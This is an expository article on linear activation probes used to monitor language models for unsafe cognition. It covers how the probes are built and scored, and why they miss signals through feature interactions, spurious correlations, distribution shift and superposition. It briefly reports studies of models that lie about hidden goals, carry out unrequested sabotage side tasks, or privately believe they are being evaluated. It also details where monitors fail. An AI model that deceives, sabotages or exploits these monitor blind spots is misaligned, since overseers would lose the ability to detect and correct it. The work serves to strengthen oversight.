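# Feature interactions and the limits of linear probes as monitors for unsafe cognition

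## Linear probes and the unsafe behaviour they are meant to detect

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers computed inside a larger neural network. In a language model, it takes numbers from partway through the model's processing of a text, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train such probes to detect unsafe cognition, meaning internal computation tied to harm, such as handling a request for help with a cyberattack or knowingly stating a falsehood. Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect misuse of user-facing versions of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

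A weighted sum handles each number separately, so it can miss a property that depends on several of them jointly (statisticians call this an interaction). How much this matters for safety depends on how models store the relevant information.

### Activations, features and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they work. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention, applies further non-linear functions, and outputs a vector of the same length, which becomes the next layer's input. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible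 next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 2 7B Chat, the open model from Meta that Braun studied, has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, each with 4,096 entries.

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the activations encode, such as a review being positive or a statement being false. Researchers often look for features as directions, which are fixed vectors in the same space as the activations. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. In the classic example from older word vectors, gender behaves like a direction that one can add or remove, since subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

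### From labelled examples to a score

Training a probe starts with examples with and without the target behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception probe from 306 true facts. They placed each fact after an instruction that the assistant is honest, and again after one that it is deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that the sentence could still end in the truth or in a lie, and recorded the activations on the remaining words. Those words are identical in both versions, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction.

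Two methods are commonly used to get weights from such data. The difference of means averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other. Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best fit the labels when the score $s = w \cdot x + b$ of an activation $x$ is converted to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations, while the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

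Suppose activations had only three entries, and the deceptive examples averaged (3, 1, 2) while the honest ones averaged (1, 2, 1). The difference, (2, −1, 1), supplies the weights. The weighted sum is 7 for the deceptive average and 1 for the honest average, so a sensible threshold is 4, halfway between them. Subtracting 4 from the weighted sum gives a score with its threshold at zero. A new activation of (2, 1, 2) has a weighted sum of 2×2 − 1×1 + 1×2 = 5 and a score of 5 − 4 = 1, so the probe flags it. (If logistic regression had produced the same weights and constant, a score of 1 would mean an estimated probability of about 0.73.) The probe is "linear" because raising an entry by one always changes the score by that entry's weight, which is 2 for the first entry, whatever the other entries are.

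A text usually has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rules are to average the scores or use only the last token's score. The probe also needs a threshold. The default for logistic regression is a score of zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half, but an operator will usually prefer to set the threshold on separate data, according to how many false alarms the system can tolerate.

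### What developers want to catch, and why they look inside

Harmful requests are the most established target. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, which are hard to classify because they closely resemble ordinary requests for defensive security work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) addresses attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its system, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute.

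Lies are harder to define. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the context contains clear evidence for it (such as a tool's output), if the model asserts it once the pressure to lie is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. This definition excludes honest mistakes and misleading truths.

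The same researchers also tried to detect hidden tasks in agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps by calling software tools. Along with the user's job, some agents received an instruction to complete a side task the user had not requested. After every tool call, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested and filled in "Yes" and "No" as answers. They then compared the probe's scores for the two answers, using a detector of false statements to detect sabotage.

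Developers might monitor activations instead of having another language model read the transcript mainly because it takes less computation. The monitored model has already computed its activations, and a linear probe adds only one weighted sum. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of comparable quality. Cunningham and colleagues used 40 times less computation than a system that runs a language-model classifier on every exchange, and flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

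The other reason is that the text may not contain the signal. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two differently trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them is lying, and with the reasoning removed their transcripts have the same structure. A probe separated their activations almost perfectly, though it was a small transformer, far larger than a linear probe. In a related case, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated activations from Claude Opus 4.6 into prose as part of an Anthropic audit (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The translations indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated in cases where its output never mentioned this.

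This second argument has a limit. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that for one fixed model the activations are a function of the input, so an observer with the whole input and unlimited computing power would learn nothing more from them. The two denials are an exception only because the models have different weights, which no transcript records. In the ordinary case the advantage of using activations is practical, because the model has already extracted the property and a classifier can detect it with little computing power.

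### How to tell whether a probe works

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two lies score 3 and 1 and two honest answers score 2 and 0, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, and flipping the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

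AUROC is convenient for research because it needs no threshold, and Bajwa and Poesio note that thresholds are not comparable between methods or between familiar and new data. A deployed monitor does need a threshold, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a more useful measure for deployment. The operator sets the threshold so that the probe flags, for example, 1% of the safe cases, then measures the share of unsafe cases it catches. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught about 43% of unsafe cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with about 55% for the best language-model monitor. They concluded that probes suit the first stage of a larger system, where a false alarm only triggers a closer look.

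The gap between the two measures can be much wider than that. Gao monitored an agent under attack from instructions planted in its tools' output, with ten attempts at each task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at the threshold meant to raise false alarms on 5% of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt. The test is small, but part of the difficulty is that false alarms accumulate across attempts. If each of ten independent safe attempts has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, the task has about a 40% chance, so limiting false alarms to 5% of tasks requires a far stricter threshold than limiting them to 5% of attempts.

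F1 is a third measure, common in work on harmful content. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall. A probe with precision 0.8 and recall 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.62. F1 changes with the threshold and with how common unsafe cases are in the test set, so F1 figures from different datasets are hard to compare.

All of these numbers depend on the test data. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on, is normal for safety probes because developers rarely have many real examples of the behaviour they want to detect. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes the training data as almost always synthetic. Performance can fall even between two public collections of test prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models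 despite Rotation* (2026), probes for unsafe prompts in four model families had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, the collection they were trained on, and 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, which other people had written using a different method. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt fell less, from 0.728 to 0.640. The probes still scored higher than this classifier on OR-Bench, but for one family the difference was within the uncertainty.

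### Are features directions at all?

A probe can only find what its labels describe, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without using labels. An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, which has many more directions than the activation has entries. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the standard form, in which an encoder turns the activation into a long list of non-negative strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total of the strengths, and the second penalty keeps the list sparse. Researchers then inspect the texts on which each direction is active and try to say what it stands for.

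SAEs and linear probes both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form is that all the features a network uses are directions. This is almost certainly false, since there are known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is that some features are directions. Plenty of evidence fits it, including results on truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and deception in particular models, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

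The weak form gives very little reason to trust a monitor, because finding that sentiment is a direction in one model doesn't show that deception is a direction in another. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, the data and the tolerable error. They also insist on separating whether a feature can be decoded from the activations, which a successful probe shows, from whether the model uses it, which takes an intervention to show. Probing papers often blur this distinction. A monitor can arguably rely on a feature that the model never uses, as long as the feature still correlates with the behaviour on new data.

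### Two kinds of failure

A linear probe may miss unsafe behaviour because the signal is present but no weighted sum can extract it. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate. A stone's colour follows from its ownership and whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's, so no fixed weight on "mine" is right in both cases, and adding a separate weight for the turn does not fix this. A probe that could multiply ownership by turn could recover the colour.

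The probe may instead have learned a different signal that happened to match the right one in training. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case where the match is exact. A model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and learns through rewards to report it truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a linear probe for the true bit on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the reason for the improvement, but it does show that a linear probe could still read the bit from the activations.

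Probes can pick up signals other than the concept they are meant to detect. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists several that earlier studies identified: negation, how probable the text is, scenarios that merely involve deception, and writing style. High accuracy does not rule this out. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found classifiers that scored well while relying heavily on features only correlated with the intended concept.

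The two failures need different fixes. A signal that lies in a combination needs a richer probe, such as a polynomial one, which adds products of activation entries to the weighted sum. A wrongly learned signal needs training data in which the right and wrong signals disagree, and a richer probe may make this failure worse because it has more ways to fit accidental patterns. A bad score on new data does not show which failure occurred, but one can find out by training a linear and a richer probe on the same examples, including some where the candidate signals disagree, and testing both on new examples of that kind. If the linear probe now does well, the problem was the original training data. If only the richer probe does well, the problem was that the linear probe is limited to a weighted sum.

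## How a function splits into main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) defines exactly what it means for a signal to lie in a combination of features. It splits a function of several variables into a constant, a main effect for each variable and an interaction for each group of two or more variables. A function with no interactions is additive, and a weighted sum is the simplest additive function.

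A linear probe can perfectly read some functions that are mostly interaction, and it does no better than chance on some functions that have no interaction at all. The split into main effects and interactions therefore doesn't determine what a linear probe can read.

### The decomposition and where it came from

In *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), Wassily Hoeffding studied averages of a function over every way of picking a few observations from a sample, such as the average height difference between two people. Splitting the function into parts makes the variance of such an average easy to calculate (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Hoeffding decomposition*). Hoeffding assumed independent observations. Charles Stone extended the idea to dependent variables in 1994, and Giles Hooker recast it as an optimisation problem in 2007 (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues,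 *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, 2026).

Any such split needs a rule to make it unique, because one can move pieces between the terms without changing the total. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. The obvious split has main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the interaction $x_1x_2$. But the main effects $-x_1$ and $x_2$ and the interaction $x_1(x_2+2)$ add up to the same function, and in this split the effect of $x_1$ looks negative.

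For independent variables, averages settle the matter. With two variables the terms are

$$f_\emptyset = E[f], \qquad f_1(x_1) = E[f \mid x_1] - E[f],$$

$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = f(x_1,x_2) - E[f \mid x_1] - E[f \mid x_2] + E[f],$$

and $f_2$ has the same form as $f_1$. Here $E[f \mid x_1]$ is the average of $f$ with $x_1$ held fixed. The main effect of $x_1$ is how far fixing $x_1$ moves the average, and the interaction is whatever the constant and the two main effects leave over. (The last formula adds the overall mean back because both conditional means contain it, so subtracting them takes it out once too often.) For any group of variables $A$, the same inclusion and exclusion gives

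$$f_A = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|B|}\, E[f \mid x_B],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of variables in $A$. Three variables produce eight terms, and $d$ variables produce $2^d$.

In Park and colleagues' example, the main effects and the interaction can be read directly off the formula's terms if both variables average zero. If they both average 1, the main effect of $x_1$ becomes $2(x_1-1)$, which is twice as steep, and the interaction becomes $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$. The function is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data.

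When the variables are independent, each of these terms averages to zero over any one of its own variables, with the others held fixed. The product of two different terms therefore also averages to zero (the terms are "orthogonal"), so their variances add up to the variance of the whole function. Dividing each term's variance by this total gives its share of the variance. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe how sensitivity analysis sums such variances into Sobol' indices, which measure a variable's importance.

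### Two yes/no features

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent features, each either 0 or 1. For example, $a$ might be 1 when a request concerns a dangerous pathogen, and $b$ might be 1 when it asks for step-by-step instructions.

$a$ XOR $b$ is 1 when exactly one of the two features is present. Suppose each is present independently with probability 1/2. The average of XOR is then 1/2 whether $a$ is fixed at 0 or at 1, so $a$ has no main effect. The same is true of $b$, so all of the variance comes from their interaction.

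A weighted sum $w_a a + w_b b$ can't rank these cases better than chance. The two positive cases score $w_a$ and $w_b$, and the two negative ones score 0 and $w_a + w_b$. If $w_a$ is greater than 0, then $w_b$ is less than $w_a + w_b$, and if $w_b$ is greater than 0, then $w_a$ is less than $w_a + w_b$. Each correctly ordered pair is matched by an incorrectly ordered one, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. Accuracy can be higher. A probe that flags every request with at least one feature classifies three of the four cases correctly, but it flags half of the negatives.

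"$a$ AND $b$" is 1 only when both features are present, which makes it the product $ab$. If each feature has probability $p$, the decomposition is

$$ab = p^2 + p(a-p) + p(b-p) + (a-p)(b-p).$$

The total variance is $p^2(1-p^2)$ and the interaction's variance is $p^2(1-p)^2$, so the interaction's share is $(1-p)/(1+p)$. This share is one third at $p = 0.5$ and 82% at $p = 0.1$, and it approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A probe that computes $a + b$ and flags anything above 1.5 still classifies every input correctly, whatever the value of $p$.

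| Function | Probability of each feature | Interaction's share of variance | Best AUROC of a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 33% | 1 |
| AND | 0.1 | 82% | 1 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0.1 | 22% | 0.988 |

A large interaction share doesn't by itself defeat a linear probe. The main-effect share of the variance measures how closely an additive function can match the exact values 0 and 1, but a probe only has to score the positive cases above the negative ones. For an AND, the main-effect share shrinks as features are added. With ten features at $p = 0.5$, it is about 1%, yet a threshold of 9.5 on the sum of the features still separates the classes perfectly.

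The last row of the table is arguably the more worrying one for a monitor. When the features are rare, XOR is mostly main effects, and $a + b$ ranks it almost perfectly. It gets only the inputs with both features wrong, and these make up 1% of the data. On data where both features are common, the same probe falls to 0.5.

AND and XOR differ less than they seem to. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that AND, OR and XOR all contain the same interaction, apart from its size and sign. Let $s$ be $+1$ when exactly one feature is present and $-1$ otherwise. At $p = 0.5$,

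$$a \text{ AND } b = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12(a-\tfrac12) + \tfrac12(b-\tfrac12) - \tfrac14 s,$$

$$a \text{ XOR } b = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 s.$$

OR has the same main effects as AND, but with $+\tfrac14 s$ and a constant of 3/4. In both functions, the main effects are strong enough to rank every true case above every false one despite the interaction. XOR has no main effects to rank its cases by.

Lengerich and colleagues built an algorithm that moves misplaced main effects out of interaction terms, and the corrections can be large. In a model of California house prices, the uncorrected interaction of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and the algorithm fixed this. They also built a model to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The size of that model's main effects, and occasionally their sign, depended on which data distribution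 they assumed. Ideally they would use the true distribution, but researchers seldom know it.

### Interactions depend on the coordinates

This decomposition takes the variables as given, which is reasonable when they are features someone has already named. For an activation, the obvious variables are its entries, but a model's features don't necessarily align with them.

The product $x_1x_2$ looks like the purest interaction there could be. If the two variables are independent and average zero, fixing either one leaves an average of zero, so both main effects vanish. But lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2010) include this identity in a discussion of projections:

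$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

Changing coordinates to $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$ turns the axes by 45 degrees and stretches them. The function $x_1 x_2$ then becomes $u^2/4 - v^2/4$, a sum of two curved main effects. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, $u$ and $v$ are also independent, and the interaction's share of the variance drops from 100% to zero.

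Rotating the axes does not help a linear probe, because it only turns one weighted sum into another. Suppose the label is whether $x_1x_2$ is positive. Flipping the signs of both variables does not change the label, but it reverses the sign of any weighted sum. Within each class, a score of 3 is therefore as likely as a score of −3, and the AUROC is 0.5. A quadratic probe can recover the label in either set of coordinates, provided its products include squares.

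Whether variables interact can depend on the choice of coordinates, and *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (Ba, Melnyk and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding coordinates with few interactions. Two variables of a smooth function don't interact if its mixed second derivative (how the slope along one variable changes with the other) is zero everywhere. The method takes first and second derivatives at many points and searches for a rotation that makes as many mixed derivatives as possible zero. In one example, a sum of two sine waves running diagonally across the plane becomes additive after a 45-degree rotation.

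For any quadratic function, some rotation of the inputs removes all the interactions, because a rotation can always make the matrix of second derivatives diagonal. The score of any quadratic probe is therefore a sum of main effects in the right basis, so saying that a signal is "in the interactions" of activation entries means little unless we also specify the basis. Whether a function is a weighted sum doesn't depend on the basis, because the second derivatives of a weighted sum are zero in every basis.

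Whether a function has an interaction also depends on the scale of its output. Lengerich and colleagues note that $\log(x_1x_2) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$ for positive variables, so taking a logarithm removes the interaction. Converting a score to a probability, as logistic regression does, can create an interaction. Suppose a probe has the additive score $4a + 4b - 6$. Adding $b$ raises the estimated probability by about 0.12 when $a$ is absent and by about 0.76 when $a$ is present, so the probability has an interaction even though the score has none. The score and the probability rank the cases identically, so they have the same AUROC.

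### Three functions that are easy to confuse

Interaction is a property of a particular function, and work on probes involves at least three of them.

The label is a function of features. For example, a developer might want to flag requests that are about a pathogen and also ask for instructions, which makes the label the AND of those two features. The task determines this function, regardless of what any model computes.

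The probe's score is a function of activation entries. For a linear probe this function has no interactions, however complicated the label is.

The model's later output, such as its probability of refusing, is also a function of features. The interactions in that function depend on what the remaining layers do.

Suppose the label is $a$ XOR $b$ and an early layer holds one direction for $a$ and another for $b$, and nothing else. With each feature present half the time, no linear probe at that layer can rank the cases. Now let the next layer compute

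$$c = \mathrm{relu}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(a+b-1),$$

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when exactly one is, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are. If the layer writes $c$ into the activation along a direction of its own, a linear probe at that layer can read the label by projecting onto this direction. The label is still an XOR of $a$ and $b$, and the probe is still a weighted sum. The model has done the non-linear work in between.

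An interaction in the label is a problem for a linear probe only if the model hasn't already computed it and represented the result linearly at the layer being probed. The Othello model apparently hadn't done this for a stone's colour, which is an XOR of whether the stone belongs to the player to move and which player that is. Moving a probe to another layer may therefore help as much as making it more complex. Experiments are needed to show how often language models represent joint conditions in this way.

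When researchers change features inside a model, they measure the effect on its later output. A strong interaction in that output shows that the later layers combine the features, but it doesn't show that a linear probe would fail. If a model refuses exactly when $a$ and $b$ are both present, and each is present independently with probability 0.1, then interaction accounts for 82% of the variance in its refusals. A weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ still predicts every refusal. Finding no interaction doesn't show that a probe would work, either. The model's chance of refusing might rise linearly with $a + b$ while the label the probe has to predict is the XOR of $a$ and $b$.

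### What correlated inputs break

The averaging formulas require independent inputs, but the entries of an activation are not independent. A feature's direction usually has non-zero components in many entries, so those entries shift together when the feature appears.

Fumagalli and colleagues apply the formula with conditional means to a weighted sum of two correlated normal variables. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both variables have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Given $x_1$, the mean of $x_2$ is $0.8x_1$, so the conditional mean of $f$ is $1.8x_1$. The formula counts all of this as the main effect of $x_1$, and likewise counts $1.8x_2$ as the main effect of $x_2$. The main effects then add up to $1.8(x_1+x_2)$, so the formula includes an "interaction" of $-0.8(x_1+x_2)$ to recover $f$, even though $f$ is a simple sum. The variances of the three terms also don't add up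 to the variance of $f$. They are 3.24, 3.24 and about 2.3, while the variance of $f$ is only 3.6.

One option is to average over $x_2$ as if it were independent of $x_1$. This gives the right answer for the simple sum, but for other functions it means evaluating $f$ at combinations that rarely or never occur in the data. In a language model, those combinations would be activations that no text produces, and the later layers' outputs for them could be almost anything.

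Hooker's approach avoids both problems by choosing all the terms together. Their sum must fit $f$ as closely as possible over the actual data distribution, and each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own variables. For $x_1 + x_2$, this correctly gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and no interaction. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (Rahman, 2014) notes that Hooker also proved this decomposition is unique, given a mild restriction on the distribution.

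*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) points out that we can no longer calculate the terms in order, from small groups of variables to larger ones. Two terms can also be correlated if neither one's variables are a subset of the other's. For example, the main effect of $x_1$ can be correlated with that of $x_2$, and the main effect of $x_3$ with the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The variances of the terms then need not add up to the total variance.

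### A closed form for yes/no and other categorical inputs

Until recently, Hooker's terms could in general only be approximated. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit solution for inputs with a finite number of categories, however those inputs depend on one another.

The idea is easiest to see with two yes/no features. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability of each combination, and define

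$$\phi(a,b) = \frac{\pm 1}{P(a,b)},$$

with a plus sign when $a$ and $b$ are equal and a minus sign when they differ. Now check whether $\phi$ is correlated with some function $g(a)$ of the first feature. Averaging $\phi \cdot g$ means multiplying by $P(a,b)$ and adding up, and the probabilities cancel. For each value of $a$, what remains is $g(a) - g(a) = 0$. The same works for $b$. So $\phi$ carries no information that either feature could supply alone, however strongly the two are correlated, and the interaction has to be a multiple of it. The requirement that the remainder be additive fixes the multiple:

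$$\frac{f(0,0) + f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0)}{\sum 1/P(a,b)}.$$

The same calculation works for AND when each feature is present half the time but the two usually appear together. Suppose both are present with probability 0.4, neither with 0.4, and each alone with 0.1. The denominator is 2.5 + 2.5 + 10 + 10 = 25 and the numerator is 1, so the multiple is 0.04. The interaction equals 0.1 when the features agree and −0.4 when they differ, so its variance is 0.04 out of a total of 0.24, or 17%, compared with 33% for independent features. If the features usually appear apart instead (0.1 for both, 0.1 for neither, 0.4 for each alone), the share is 44%. Each feature is present half the time in all three cases, and the same linear probe is perfect in all of them.

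With more variables, Ferrere and colleagues build a similar set of functions for every group of variables and solve a system of linear equations for the coefficients. An exact solution is practical for up to roughly 10,000 combinations of inputs, and thirteen yes/no features already produce 8,192. For larger problems, they keep only some of the terms, usually starting with the main effects.

In their experiments, how well main effects reproduced a model's output depended on the task. Main effects almost exactly reproduced the output of a model that classifies mushrooms from 22 attributes, but explained only 0.3% of the variance for a model that classifies poker hands. This is to be expected, since a single card gives very little information about whether a hand contains a pair.

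### When some combinations never occur

If some combinations of inputs are missing from the data, the decomposition is no longer unique. Ferrere and colleagues give the example of two yes/no features that are never both present. Only three combinations remain, and a constant plus two main effects can fit any function of them, so the interaction term is redundant. Their algorithm adds simple terms first, so it would leave the interaction out.

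On such data XOR is exactly $a + b$, so a linear probe trained there would score perfectly but fail on any request with both features. Neither the probe's score nor a decomposition of the label on the training data could show this failure, because the data contains no such requests.

The split is also not unique when a model has already computed a joint condition. Suppose the variables are $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $c$ always equals $a$ XOR $b$. A label equal to $c$ can be correctly described as either an interaction of $a$ and $b$ or a main effect of $c$. Starting with the simplest terms selects $c$, which is also the description that matters for building a linear probe. An analyst who measured only $a$ and $b$ would find a pure interaction and might wrongly conclude that a linear probe could not predict the label.

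Activation entries are continuous, so the categorical formula doesn't apply to them directly. *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, by Ferrere and colleagues, extends it to continuous variables, provided the data's density stays above some positive minimum throughout a box. Strongly correlated activations may not meet this condition. In tests on ordinary tables of data, main effects and pairwise interactions recovered at least 85% of the variance of the fitted models, but the largest table had only 81 variables. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million pairs, and even the simplest version of the method needs a coefficient for each. Measuring interactions in a language model therefore requires selecting a few features first or using an estimator that needs less computation.

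### Comparing two populations

Since the decomposition depends on the data, comparing decompositions from two datasets is risky. A developer might compare them to learn whether a probe's average score is higher in deployment than in testing because the inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and score did. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows that functional ANOVA can attribute such a difference to the wrong cause.

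Their example uses $f = x_1 + x_2$ in both populations, with independent variables. Both variables average zero in population H, but in population K the average of $x_1$ is $\mu$. The main effect of $x_1$ is $x_1$ in H and $x_1 - \mu$ in K, because the method centres each main effect on its own population. The two main effects therefore differ by $-\mu$ even though the function is the same and only the distribution of $x_1$ has changed. Someone who compares them may wrongly conclude that the outcome depends on $x_1$ differently in K.

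The constant term shifts by $+\mu$, so the errors cancel and the total is still correct. The individual terms are wrong, though, and they are the reason for using a decomposition.

Quintero and colleagues prove that, for a sum of effects of independent variables, this mistake disappears only if every effect has the same average in both populations. More generally, if the populations differ at all, some function will produce the mistake (they assume that K covers every kind of input found in H). Because of distribution shift, the populations differ for almost every safety probe.

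Using one fixed reference distribution for both populations prevents the error. Hooker's earlier version of functional ANOVA did this by averaging evenly over a box of possible inputs. But much of that box may contain inputs that never occur, where a trained model's output means nothing, and this problem led to the later version. Quintero and colleagues do not resolve the conflict between keeping the distribution fixed and avoiding such inputs. For a monitor, it is probably safer to apply the same probe to both datasets and look at the scores directly, and to treat a change in the main effects as a reason to check the inputs first.

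## What theory says linear and non-linear probes can recover

A linear probe can fail even when the label is a single feature, with no interaction between features. This can happen under superposition, when a layer stores more features than its activations have entries. Some feature directions must then overlap, so a probe for one feature also responds to others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many entries a layer needs for linear probes to read every feature despite this overlap, and compared that with the number a non-linear decoder needs.

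### Storing a feature and reading it

Take $m$ features with values $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and activations with $d$ entries. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear storage means that the activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m.$$

Linear reading means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation $x$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the feature's value $z_i$, $|b_i \cdot x - z_i| < \epsilon$, on every input considered. This condition is about recovering feature values from the activation, while the first condition is about how the model builds it.

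A small example shows that a linear probe can fail to recover features that another decoder can recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes small trained networks that fit five features into two dimensions, with directions $a_1$ to $a_5$ pointing in order at the corners of a regular pentagon. If each feature is 0 or 1 and at most two are present, the 16 possible combinations all give different activations, so some decoder can recover every feature without error.

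However, no linear probe can detect feature 2. When features 1 and 3 are present, the activation is $0.62a_2$, which points in the same direction as feature 2 alone. The activations for "2 and 4" and "2 and 5" average $0.19a_2$. Any weighted sum therefore gives these two positive cases an average score between its scores for two negative cases, "1 and 3" and the empty input, so no threshold can separate the positive cases from the negative ones.

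### The cost of using a weighted sum

The general bounds assume that at most $k$ features are active in any text and that the decoder must work for every combination of $k$ features. In the table, $c$ is a constant that differs between rows, and the last column omits a factor of $\log k$.

| Decoder | Entries needed, up to a constant | Features that $d$ entries can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | $k\log(m/k)$ | about $k\,e^{cd/k}$ |
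| Linear | between $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ and $k^2\log m$ | about $e^{cd/k^2}$ |

The non-linear row is an older result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few non-zero parts from few measurements. Its decoder selects the set of feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation. This gives the contribution of each active feature.

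A linear probe uses the same weights for every text, so it can't subtract the contributions of whichever other features are present. The contributions of $k$ features can add up to $k$ times that of one, so keeping the total error below $\epsilon$ requires each overlap between feature directions to stay below $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so this takes around $k^2/\epsilon^2$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove their upper bound with random directions of this kind. The chance that a given pair overlaps too much falls exponentially as $d$ grows, so covering all pairs of the $m$ features only adds a factor of $\log m$.

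The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every arrangement, including those where a feature's probe vector differs from its storage direction. The overlaps $b_i \cdot a_j$ form an $m \times m$ table whose rank (its number of independent rows) is at most $d$. A theorem by Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and small values elsewhere must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than $\epsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some probe receives this much interference from each of at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of them push its score in the same direction, so a text with exactly $k$ of these features shifts the score by more than $\epsilon$.

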